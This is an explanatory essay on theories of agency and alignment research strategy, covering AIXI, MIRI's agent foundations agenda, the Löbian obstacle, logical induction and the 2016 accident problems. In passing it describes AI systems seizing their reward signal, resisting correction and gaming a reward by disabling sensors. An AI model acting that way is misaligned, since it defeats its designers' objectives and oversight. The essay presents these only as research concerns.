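# How belief in a simple theory of agency shapes alignment research strategy

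## What a simple theory of agency would be

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Researchers can study what it means in general for a system to have goals and pursue them well, or they can run experiments on models that companies have already trained. Money and people are limited, so most research groups favor one approach, and their choice depends partly on what they believe about agency, the capacity to pursue goals. If goal pursuit follows a few compact principles, as the motion of bodies does, researchers can use those principles to learn something about every capable AI system, including those not yet built. But if goal pursuit is as irregular as animal anatomy, a general theory will miss most of what matters about a particular system, and researchers will do better to study that system directly.

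### Agents, goals and beliefs

*Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) compares five meanings of "agent". In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else. In business today, Benthall and Clark argue, "agentic AI" mostly means a way of delivering multi-step AI tools to companies. In the classic AI textbook sense, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them to achieve specified goals. A theory of agency needs something close to the textbook sense. It would define an agent as a system whose behaviour people can usefully describe as choosing actions to achieve its goals, based on its beliefs. Its goals are what its actions tend to bring about, and its beliefs are its estimates of how the world is, which can be wrong.

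Goals and beliefs can fail separately. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a delivery drone, which could carry a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. Even with the harmless goal, a drone whose map marks a highway as the customer's address will set the pizza down in traffic. Levine also treats agency as a matter of degree. A thermostat holds a room at a temperature, but only while the equipment around it stays the same. If someone connects it to a cooling unit instead of a heater, every drop in temperature makes it cool the room further. A more capable agent would adapt to the rewiring, and describing it in terms of goals and beliefs would predict much more of its behavior than the same description does for a thermostat.

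Theoretical alignment researchers use mathematics and conceptual analysis to study what ideal reasoning, decision-making and goal pursuit consist of. Much of this work is called agent foundations. Empirical alignment researchers learn by training, testing and inspecting real AI systems.

Those real systems are built by machine learning, in which nobody writes the rules the finished system will follow. Engineers start with a neural network, a function with as many as trillions of adjustable numbers called weights, and choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its examples. A language model predicts the next word or word-fragment of a text, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the one that came next. The training program computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest, and steps the opposite way: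 $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $w$ is the weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. With a single weight and the loss $(w-3)^2$, the slope at $w = 1$ is −4, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.4 and cuts the loss from 4 to 2.56. Training repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over enormous quantities of text. The formula contains no term for goals or beliefs, so if the finished system has any, they arose because they helped to lower the loss, and the engineers have to discover them afterwards.

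### The expected-utility rule

The most familiar candidate for a principle of agency comes from economics. Give each possible outcome $o$ a number $U(o)$, its utility, which records how much the agent wants it. Let $P(o \mid a)$ be the probability that the agent assigns to the outcome if it takes action $a$. The expected-utility rule is to choose

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o),$$

that is, the action with the highest average utility, where each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. The goal sits in $U$ and the beliefs sit in $P$.

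Suppose the drone can fly a short route across a bay or a long route inland. It assigns a 20% probability to a storm over the bay. On-time delivery is worth 10, late delivery is worth 6, and losing the drone in a storm is worth −20. The short route has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. The long route guarantees a late delivery, which is worth 6, so the drone should go inland. If it assigned a storm only a 10% probability, the short route would score 7 and the drone should take it. The short route would also score 7 if the probability stayed at 20% but the owner valued the loss of the drone at −5. The choice depends only on how the options compare, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, would not change it.

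The rule implies that the drone should value information, even though the rule has no separate principle of curiosity. If the drone gets a perfect weather forecast before it chooses, it will take the short route in the 80% of cases without a storm and get 10, and go inland in the rest and get 6. Its average will be 9.2, compared with 6 without the forecast, so it should give up as much as 3.2 units of utility for the forecast. People hope a theory of agency will let them derive behaviour in this way, though whether competent agents must maximise utility at all is disputed.

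One obstacle to building a machine that follows the rule is the amount of computation required. An agent with ten possible actions at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ sequences of actions to compare, and Levine calls the assumption of unbounded computing a serious drawback of the classical picture. A school of theoretical neuroscience tries to reduce the computation by modelling the agent as a predictor with a restricted set of beliefs. In that account, a goal is a probability distribution over what the agent will observe. For example, a creature that assigns almost all its probability to a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Levine shows that the two accounts share much of their mathematics, since the logarithm of the goal distribution can serve as a utility. However, the predictor also values information directly, while the utility maximiser has to work out how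 the information would be useful.

The other obstacle is that the rule takes the probabilities as given, but an agent in an unfamiliar world needs a way to assign them.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter, a theorist at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, proposed an answer to the question of where the probabilities come from. His ideal agent, AIXI, fits in one line, which Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives as

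$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,\right] \sum_{q\,:\;U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Time runs in cycles from 1 to $m$, where $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$ and then receives an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$, such as +1 for winning a game of chess. The equation gives the action for the current cycle and is easiest to read from right to left.

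Each $q$ is a computer program that serves as a hypothesis about the world. Given the agent's actions, it prints the observations and rewards that would follow. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches the whole sequence of observations and rewards, past and future, which excludes any program that gets the past wrong. The program's length in bits is $\ell(q)$, and its weight, $2^{-\ell(q)}$, halves with every extra bit. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end. The other sums average over the observations and rewards that might come next, and each "max" selects the agent's best action, in the order in which the events will happen.

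If AIXI has two levers and has pulled the left one five times, earning a reward each time, its history fits a 10-bit program in which the left lever always gives a reward. It also fits a 13-bit program in which the left lever gives a reward the first five times and the right lever does from then on. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so if these were the only two programs, AIXI would assign a probability of 8/9 to the left lever giving another reward. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that don't fit its history. If the sixth pull of the left lever earned nothing, AIXI would eliminate the shorter program and switch to the right lever.

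Ray Solomonoff introduced the weights in the 1960s, decades before AIXI, as a general method for predicting sequences, now called Solomonoff induction. Hutter's 2000 paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, defines them using a universal machine that reads fair coin flips as its program. The probability of a string is the chance that the machine's output begins with it, and a particular 10-bit program comes up on average once in 1,024 tries. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) derives the prediction method from four general principles. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains how Hutter got from prediction to action. He took Bellman's equations, the standard mathematics for planning over many steps, and replaced the environment's unknown true probabilities with Solomonoff's distribution. The only assumption about the world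 is that some computer program could generate it.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains the sense in which AIXI is optimal. Some other agent may do better in a given environment, but none earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. The paper also points out that AIXI explores without being told to. While AIXI is uncertain, an experiment that could reveal a better course of action has a high expected reward, and once AIXI is sure enough of its surroundings, it stops experimenting. The drone's weather forecast is a specific case of this behavior.

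No computer can run AIXI. To evaluate the last sum exactly, a machine would have to determine which programs will ever print the required output. Some programs run forever without printing the next symbol, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never finish. A computer can add each program to the sum once it prints the output, so the total approaches the true value from below, but it can never determine how much is still missing.

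A theory can be short even if it requires a calculation that is impossible to carry out. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best opening move, but nobody has been able to compute it, even though chess is finite. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) observe that general-purpose learning algorithms that would be optimal with infinite computing power fit easily into 100 lines of Python. They add that this leaves open whether any comparably general algorithm can run on realistic hardware, and whether such an algorithm would be simple.

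### What physicists get from a short equation

To count as simple, a theory of agency would also need what Newtonian mechanics has: few principles, a wide reach, and usable approximations whose errors people can estimate. Newton's second law, $m\,\ddot{x} = F$, is a differential equation, which means it relates a quantity to its rates of change. The force on a body determines how quickly its velocity changes. Together with the law of gravitation, it covers falling stones, tides and the orbits of planets. Often nobody can solve the equations with a formula, and no general method of that kind works even for three bodies that attract one another. But a computer can advance the bodies by a small time interval, recalculate the forces and repeat, and the error shrinks as the interval does. An engineer can also ignore small effects, such as the pull of Jupiter on a cannonball, which makes no practical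 difference to its flight.

By that standard, AIXI does well on the number of principles, but its reach is harder to judge. Hutter argues that planning, creativity, reasoning and most other facets of intelligence are built into the equation or emerge from it. He grants, though, that most of these claims have yet to be proved. There is also little evidence of useful approximations. In 2012 he reported that a scaled-down version had learnt tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules, and he thought this finally answered the complaint that his work was only a theory. Fourteen years later, Genewein and colleagues, Hutter among them, write that practical algorithms that scale are still elusive. They compare the situation to thermodynamics, which does not provide a recipe for a modern combustion engine.

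Gradient descent is a second example of why counting a theory's principles is not enough. As the training steps become smaller, the procedure approaches the differential equation $\dot{w} = -\nabla L(w)$, where $w$ is the network's weights and $L$ is its error. This equation is as compact as Newton's. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved it exactly for a toy network, described by Levine, whose layers only multiply their input by matrices. Each pattern in the data has a strength $s$. If a two-layer network starts from suitable weights, the amount it has learnt of a pattern, $a$, obeys $\tau \dot{a} = 2a(s-a)$, where $\tau$ sets the time scale. This amount stays near zero at first, then rises in an S-shaped curve and levels off at $s$. The network learns stronger patterns earlier, so its error can fall in a series of drops separated by long flat stretches. Finding exact solutions of this kind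 for the nonlinear networks that companies train is still an open problem. Researchers therefore have the equation of motion for training but cannot, in general, use it to calculate which goals a given network will acquire.

A simple theory of agency would be a compact set of principles from which people could derive much of the behaviour of many different agents. Hutter's reason to expect one is that simple rules often underlie complicated appearances. For example, repeating the step $z \to z^2 + c$ produces endlessly intricate fractals, and all of chemistry rests on a short list of physical laws. These examples show that messy behaviour is weak evidence against a simple theory. They give less support to the hope that the theory would be useful, because chemists who accept all of those laws still rely on experiments. People who doubt that agency has a simple theory often compare it to biology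 instead. In 2018, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or like evolutionary fitness, as worded in *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki.

### Three claims that come apart

Someone who says that agency is simple may mean any of three things. The existence claim is that a simple theory exists, at least for idealised agents. The application claim is that the theory is usefully informative about the AI systems people actually build. The timing claim is that researchers can find the theory and use it before AI systems become too powerful to correct. The application and timing claims both depend on the existence claim, which could be true even if they are false.

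The belief that a simple theory exists is common well outside alignment research. Poggio Lab, a group at MIT, believes that intelligence must rest on fundamental principles, as physics does. It compares present AI to the study of electricity between Volta in 1800 and Maxwell in 1864, when there were useful devices but no theory. The comparison also suggests, though, that the theory may come only after the technology is widely used, since telegraph wires already crossed continents by the time Maxwell had his equations.

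Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accept the existence claim and doubt much of the application claim. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that intelligence has regularities that can be understood, because the same kind of brain that chipped handaxes went on to invent nuclear reactors. But they think it unclear whether a large language model could have a description that is both complete and short, since the machinery behind one piece of its behaviour could be spread over a thousand places in the network. They compare this to fire, which chemists understand even though they cannot look at a log and pick out the fragment that will become the first ember to float away. A description can be useful without being complete, and Yudkowsky and Soares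 do not rule out that scientists will someday understand such models. Someone could go further on the same grounds and reject the application claim entirely, while still accepting that intelligence in general can be understood. Hutter draws a similar distinction between ideal rational behaviour, which he thinks a formula can capture, and human intelligence, which he expects to be messy.

Genewein and colleagues argue that training a very large network to predict varied text can count as a limited approximation to Solomonoff's method. If so, the theory of ideal agents already bears on language models. They say that arguments of this kind are neither complete nor conclusive, and that the gap between AIXI and today's practice is significant.

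The timing claim can fail even if the other two are true, and MIRI's position is an example. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) said its new focus was informing policymakers and the public about the danger from AI. It had explained why in its strategy update that January, saying the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. That forecast covers both experimental and theoretical work, and it depends on both how fast AI advances and how hard the problem is. Yudkowsky and Soares still hold that people could in principle develop a mature science of intelligence and use it to solve alignment, but they say humanity is nowhere near doing so. Genewein and colleagues, who do not share MIRI's forecast of extinction, also allow that engineers may build superintelligence before anyone has unified its theoretical foundations.

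## From intelligible intelligence to a research agenda, 2010–2016

Several years before MIRI published a research programme that depended on how simple a theory of intelligence could be, people there were already asking that question. In 2010, Salamon and colleagues, two of whom worked at the institute, called intelligence "highly intelligible" if a few simple principles, like those of physics, are enough to yield efficient algorithms for it. At the other extreme, such algorithms can only be a collection of solutions to special cases. Requiring efficient algorithms makes this test stricter than the existence claim, and AIXI fails it because no computer can run it.

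Both extremes had defenders. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", and that the engineering project would come after the conceptual breakthroughs. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared the human mind to a Swiss army knife, a set of separate tools that evolution added one at a time to suit our ancestors' surroundings. If they are right, AI will progress as engineers accumulate specialised techniques for more and more tasks.

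### Six forecasts

Salamon and colleagues suspected that many disagreements about the future of AI come partly from different estimates of how intelligible intelligence is, so they worked out what a high estimate would imply. Human-level AI would come from a conceptual breakthrough rather than from the gradual addition of hardware or special-purpose tricks, so it would arrive without much warning. If progress came through neuroscience, researchers would understand the brain's principles well enough to build an AI on them before they could copy a whole brain into software.

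Another forecast is that AIs that surpassed people would have a large advantage in designing still better AI algorithms, so machine intelligence might grow rather suddenly once it passed the human level. The last is that people might be able to understand intelligence well enough to design powerful AIs with transparent workings and demonstrate that these AIs are safe even far above human level.

They expected that if intelligence has low intelligibility, AI would develop gradually and produce black-box technologies. Engineers would copy heuristics from the brain, because repeating evolution's search for a brain design would take too much computation. The resulting systems would be too complicated for engineers to prove how they would behave or control them in advance. Today's neural networks fit the black-box part of that description, because engineers have to discover how they work after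 building them.

High intelligibility gives safety researchers better tools but less time to use them. Someone who believed all six forecasts would have a reason to start on the theory early, because by the time the breakthrough was visible to everyone, there might be little time left to prove anything about the systems that followed from it.

### What the evidence was worth

As mathematical evidence, Salamon and colleagues cite an algorithm by Hutter that finds and runs a nearly optimal program for any problem in a given class. Its running time is at most five times the best provable bound for that class, plus a constant that doesn't grow with the problem. But the constant is impractically large, so the result has the same weakness as the short universal learning algorithms. Computer hardware is a more encouraging case because one fairly simple design can run almost any program people want.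 Since an AI needs hardware, part of the problem of building one already has an intelligible solution.

The No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, limit how general any intelligence can be. Suppose a learner has seen the digits 0, 0, 0, 0 and has to guess whether the next is 0 or 1. If every possible continuation is equally likely, half begin with 0 and half with 1, so no method of guessing does better than chance. More data would not help. A learner can do better only if its guesses suit the world it is in, which raises the question of how much human success comes from such tuning. Salamon and colleagues conclude that if one sort of intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must share some regularity that it exploits. A simple theory of agency would therefore be partly a theory about the world. Solomonoff's weights, which favour short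 programs, assume one such regularity.

The biological evidence starts with brain size. If intelligence is highly intelligible, evolution should be able to make a smarter animal by adding more copies of existing brain structures, much as an engineer speeds up a parallel computer by adding circuits. If it isn't, each gain should need new tricks, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book will produce the numbers in the second half. Brain size does correlate with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species.

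The correlation is some evidence, but it can't show that larger brains contain only more of the same circuits, since they may also be organised differently. It is also in some tension with the first forecast. If more copies of the same circuits are enough, engineers might reach human-level AI by adding hardware, which is one of the gradual routes that high intelligibility was supposed to make less likely. Both could be true if finding the circuit takes a breakthrough and reaching human level then takes only more hardware. In that case, though, brain size is weak evidence about how hard the breakthrough would be.

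Complex learning also evolved separately in several lineages, including octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. Their last common ancestor resembled a flatworm, so complex learning seems fairly easy to evolve once an animal has a nervous system. Salamon and colleagues add that nervous systems themselves may have needed an extraordinary coincidence. We would find such a coincidence in our past however rare it was, because observers exist only on planets where it happened. Even without that complication, evolution works by trial and error, without understanding, so an ability that evolves easily can still be hard to explain.

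The rest of the evidence is mixed. Human brains are excellent at ancestral tasks such as navigation and poor at long mental arithmetic, which suggests that the brain is a set of specialized tools. But people can also put those tools to new uses, such as picturing an abstract problem. Human communities have become more capable through simple, general inventions such as the scientific method and through many specific ones such as potato farming and plastics. AI research up to 2010 included both general methods such as Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, and special tricks such as Google's PageRank algorithm for ranking web pages.

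Salamon and colleagues concluded that this evidence "weakly" suggests that AI design may be relatively intelligible, and they called the evidence extremely preliminary. In their introduction they made the slightly stronger claim that it "modestly" favoured intelligibility. Either claim would give little support to a research programme that needed intelligibility to be likely.

### The case for theory first

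Four years later, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's research programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They asked how people could build a system smarter than themselves that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to get the system to cooperate while people correct their mistakes. Most of the problems they thought researchers could tackle right away belonged to the first question, which they called highly reliable agent design. They chose problems that few others were studying, that were specific to alignment, and that people could not safely leave to an AI. They considered program verification crucial but left it out because it already had an active research community.

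Their argument for doing theory first begins with the observation that nobody had a satisfying account of good reasoning for an agent that is part of the world and has limited time to think. Solomonoff's method and AIXI place the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by a channel for observations and actions. AIXI also maximises a reward that it observes, and a very capable agent of that type would probably find ways to seize control of the reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. Agreeing that no satisfying account exists doesn't require believing that agency has a simple theory. Someone who thinks agency is as irregular as anatomy could agree, and also think that there will never be such an account.

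The next premise is that designers without such an account will make mistakes that their tests don't catch. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a search program meant to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. Similarly, a system smarter than people could find strategies its designers never imagined, so they would have to rely on intuition to conclude from successful tests that it will work in the world.

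Soares and Fallenstein use the history of chess to show how a theory would help. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described an ideal solution in which a program searches a tree of every possible continuation to find the best move. No computer can build the whole tree, but a programmer who knows about it understands what a practical chess program is meant to approximate and has grounds for trusting one shortcut over another.

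It is at least as plausible that designers will make mistakes if agency has no simple theory. But the claim that an account of good reasoning would prevent many of those mistakes depends on there being such a theory, and on the application claim. Chess is a favourable example because its rules are short and known in advance, while a machine acting in the world would have to discover the rules as it went.

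The argument's next premise is that a small mistake in a powerful system's goal might be catastrophic. An agent can achieve almost any goal better with more resources, so a powerful system whose goal is slightly wrong could compete with people for the resources they depend on and resist attempts to correct it. The premise depends on how powerful AI becomes and how many chances people get to repair it, and it would be just as worrying if no theory could explain intelligence.

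Soares and Fallenstein conclude from these premises that theoretical understanding should come first. They grant that practice has often run ahead of theory, but think this is too risky for a safety-critical technology. Their conclusion depends on all three claims, though the premises mostly do not: there has to be an account to find, it has to bear on the machines people build, and researchers have to find it in time. If any of these is false, theory cannot remove the danger that the premises describe. Daniel Dewey, of the funder Open Philanthropy, later doubted that the work would apply to real systems.

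Soares and Fallenstein wrote that the problems in their agenda looked open to progress, though it was less clear that anyone could fully solve them. They accepted that early work might turn out to be irrelevant, but thought that failing to prepare was the larger risk. The agenda therefore depends less on intelligence being intelligible than it may seem to. A modest chance that a theory exists can justify some research if the stakes are high enough, but it can't by itself justify preferring that research to other work on the same danger, because the stakes are the same for both.

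The agenda keeps one part of the 2010 outlook, the forecast that people could understand intelligence well enough to make it safe, but doesn't rely on a conceptual breakthrough coming before human-level AI. Soares and Fallenstein thought engineers might reach superintelligence with heuristics they poorly understood, and that it was unlikely anyone could then align the result. So the theory would have to help people judge systems designed without it in mind. They wanted both a precise statement of the problem a system should solve and an explanation of why a particular practical system solves it. Only the statement could come before the system existed. Its value was in making sure people asked the right questions, an aim close to what MIRI later called deconfusion.

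### Copies and successors

One problem on the agenda is that the expected-utility rule doesn't define what "would happen" if an agent took an action. A computer program with fixed inputs will take exactly one action. To compare its options, it has to consider worlds in which it takes a different action, and nobody has a general method for working out what else would change in those worlds.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets $3 and leaves the other with nothing. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed, since neither program can physically affect the other. Defecting then gains a dollar whatever the copy does, so both defect and get $1. But the two programs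 must make the same move, so the only possible results are $2 each or $1 each, and cooperating is better. The right answer is less obvious when the resemblance is imperfect. If the other program matches its move 98% of the time, taking that figure at face value gives an average of $1.96 for cooperating and $1.04 for defecting. A decision theory would have to explain when an agent should take such a figure at face value, and whether the same algorithm written in another programming language counts as a copy.

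Some progress had come in 2014, when Mihály Bárász and several co-authors studied programs that can read each other's source code and choose their moves based on what they can prove about the opponent. They found programs that cooperate with each other in a single round and that no opponent can exploit.

Another problem would arise if an AI improved itself or designed a successor, because the result would depend on how well the first system reasoned about the second. If the first system could calculate what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would be no smarter, so the first system has to trust it on general grounds.

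The obvious way to do that fails in formal logic, and MIRI called the failure the Löbian obstacle. Imagine a parent agent that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, using a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The parent would like to reason that the successor will do only what it has proved safe, that whatever the system proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe. The trouble is the belief that whatever the system proves is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that for any sentence $S$,

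$$\text{if } \vdash \Box S \to S, \text{ then } \vdash S.$$

Here $\vdash$ means that the system can prove what follows, and $\Box S$ means that $S$ has a proof in the system. In words, if the system can prove that $S$ is true if it has a proof, then the system can prove $S$. An agent that trusted its own proofs in general would also have to trust them about $1 = 2$, and by the theorem it could then prove that $1 = 2$.

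The parent could avoid this by reasoning in a stronger system than its successor, since a stronger system can often show that a weaker one is reliable. But then each generation would have to reason in a weaker system than the last, even though each is meant to be an improvement. Soares and Fallenstein report partial solutions in toy models. They also address the suspicion that the obstacle is an artefact of formal logic, given that practical agents will reason with probabilities. They reply that early attempts to combine probability with logic ran into similar trouble, and that an agent making a dangerous change to itself might want something close to a formal proof.

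### Logical induction

Reasoning with probabilities about mathematics raised a separate problem, logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a box that contains an elaborate machine of chutes and levers. A ball dropped in at the top comes out of one of two openings. An observer might know exactly how the machine is built and still not know which opening it will be, because working it out takes too long. Any agent that thinks about the consequences of a plan will have this kind of uncertainty.

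Standard probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about mathematical facts. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, and in logic a mathematical truth follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation.

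*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way for a limited reasoner to assign probabilities to such claims. It is the most developed result from the agenda's list of problems. The paper treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. Each sentence $\phi$ of a formal language has a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day $n$ the reasoner sets a price $P_n(\phi)$, and anyone may buy or sell at that price. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 50%, its share costs 50 cents. A slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved sentences, $D_n$.

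The traders are computer programs. Each day a trader looks at the prices so far and decides how many shares to buy or sell, and the time it takes may grow only as a polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. To judge its success, Garrabrant and colleagues add up its cash and shares in every plausible world, meaning every way of assigning true and false to the sentences that fits what the theorem prover has published and respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if the set of values

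$$\left\{\, W\!\left(\textstyle\sum_{i \le n} T_i\right) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ plausible on day } n \,\right\}$$

has a floor but no ceiling. $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$, including the cash that changes hands, and $W(\cdot)$ is its value in world $W$. In other words, the trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the market always prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents, and the theorem prover doesn't publish a proof until day 10. A trader buys one share a day. By day 9 it is down $4.50 in the worst plausible world, where its shares are worthless. On day 10 every share becomes worth $1, and from then on the trader gains 50 cents a day without end, so it has exploited the market. The floor in the definition rules out a gambler who keeps raising the stakes to recover earlier losses, because that gambler's possible losses have no limit.

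A trader can also profit without knowing whether any particular sentence is true. Suppose the theorem prover has shown that at least one of two sentences is true but hasn't proved either one individually. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5. In every plausible world the shares are worth at least $10.

The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices satisfy it is called a logical inductor.

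To illustrate the criterion, suppose the market prices a new claim each day that a certain digit of π is a 7. The positions grow so quickly that nobody could calculate the $n$th digit by day $n$, although writing down the claim is easy. If the market keeps pricing new claims at 15 cents, a trader can sell one share, wait until the theorem prover settles the claim, then sell another. Over a hundred sales, the trader collects $15 and, if about one digit in ten is a 7, pays out about $10. A run of sevens may put the trader behind for a while, but it never has more than one unsettled share, and its profit grows without limit in the long run. If the price were stuck at 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying instead. The market can avoid exploitation only if its prices for new claims approach 10 cents. Once the theorem prover settles a claim, its price goes to $1 or zero.

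The theorem behind this example covers any list of claims that a program can write out quickly and that the theorem prover will eventually settle. If a proportion $p$ of the claims are true, and no rule of the kind available to traders can pick out an infinite selection with a different proportion, then $P_n(\phi_n)$ approaches $p$. The example assumes that the digits of π meet these conditions, since mathematicians have not proved that a tenth of them are sevens or that no quick rule can predict them.

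Garrabrant and colleagues prove many other properties in the same way, by supposing that the prices lack the property and then constructing a trader that would profit. If the price of some sentence kept swinging up and down forever, a trader could buy low and sell high each time, so every price must settle. If a program can quickly generate a list of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches $1, even if its proof won't appear until much later. They compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones. Given endless time, a logical inductor can also predict sequences of data at least as well as Solomonoff's method, up to a constant factor in the probabilities.

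### How the prices are found, and what they are good for

The main theorem is that for any theorem prover of this kind, a computer program can produce prices that meet this criterion. The program lists all the polynomial-time traders and gives each a series of fixed budgets that cap its losses. It combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list and adding one more each day. Then it searches for prices at which the large trader can make at most a tiny profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true. If any single trader could exploit the market, the large trader would exploit it too, and since these prices prevent that, no single trader can.

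Such prices exist because a trader's orders must vary smoothly with the price. To see why this rule is needed, suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day $n$ is below 80 cents. If the price is below 80 cents, a share is worth $1 and everyone should buy. If it is 80 cents or more, the share is worthless and everyone should sell. If traders switched abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be stable. With smooth orders, there is a price at which they do neither, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it approaches 80 cents.

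This also lets the reasoner partly get around the obstacle to trusting itself. A logical inductor working from Peano arithmetic can't become certain that the axioms are free of contradictions. But for any computable function $f$, by day $n$ it assigns a probability close to 1 to the claim that no contradiction has a proof shorter than $f(n)$ symbols. It also comes to expect its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. This falls short of what the agenda asked for, because the future reasoner is the same one with more time to think, and a successor with a new design and its own plans is harder to trust.

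The result is impressive evidence for the existence claim. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that people had wanted from a reasoner with limited time. They designed their logical inductor to have only two, that a computer can calculate its probabilities and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and proved that ten more follow. People hope that a simple theory of agency will also derive so much from so little. However, a logical inductor only forms beliefs. It has no goals and chooses no actions, so at best this is a theory of one part of an agent. One of the remaining properties is mathematically incompatible with others on the list, and the inductor lacks two more, efficiency and the ability to direct its thinking towards the questions that matter for a decision. For example, nobody could make it concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number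 above 2 is the sum of two primes.

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". One reason is the amount of computation, since the program has to account for more traders each day. A more fundamental reason is that the guarantees concern only the long run. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still satisfy the criterion, so the criterion doesn't constrain what the reasoner believes on any given day.

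There is also no general way to calculate how long the wait will be. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any threshold below $1, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that threshold. A computer could then determine whether any given sentence has a proof by searching for one while checking whether the sentence's price misses a deadline. A sentence without a proof would eventually miss a deadline, because its price settles below $1. No general procedure can decide which sentences have proofs, so no such program can exist. An engineer therefore couldn't use the theory to find out whether an AI's beliefs were reliable yet.

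A year later, in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) added that the way their inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. A compact criterion had led them to an algorithm whose individual steps were still hard to interpret. In 2016 they had suggested that the practical benefit would come indirectly, as they thought it had with Solomonoff's method. Nobody can run that method either, but machine learning often uses the same pattern of consulting many predictors, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity. This resemblance doesn't show that engineers needed the theory to find the pattern.

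## Programmes that did not wait for a theory, 2016–2018

In 2016, the year of *Logical Induction*, the program AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go. It relied partly on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Some researchers thought alignment work could start from systems like this one, whether or not anyone ever found a theory of ideal reasoning. One group listed accidents that machine-learning researchers could already study by experiment. Paul Christiano, a member of that group, also asked how people could align human-level AI if engineers built it with existing methods.

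Both projects could succeed even if agency has a simple theory. They depend on future AI resembling present learning systems closely enough for the lessons to apply.

### Accidents with a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues define an accident as harmful, unexpected behaviour from a system whose designers intended a different result. They thought that scenarios about superintelligence could make discussions of accidents speculative and imprecise, and that researchers would usually get further by studying practical problems in modern machine learning. They illustrate five such problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

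The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, which is a negative side effect. If it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision, which is reward hacking. In both cases the designers gave it the wrong objective. Sometimes they know the right objective, but checking it often is impractical. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody wants to answer a question about every object on the floor. Amodei and colleagues call this the problem of scalable oversight.

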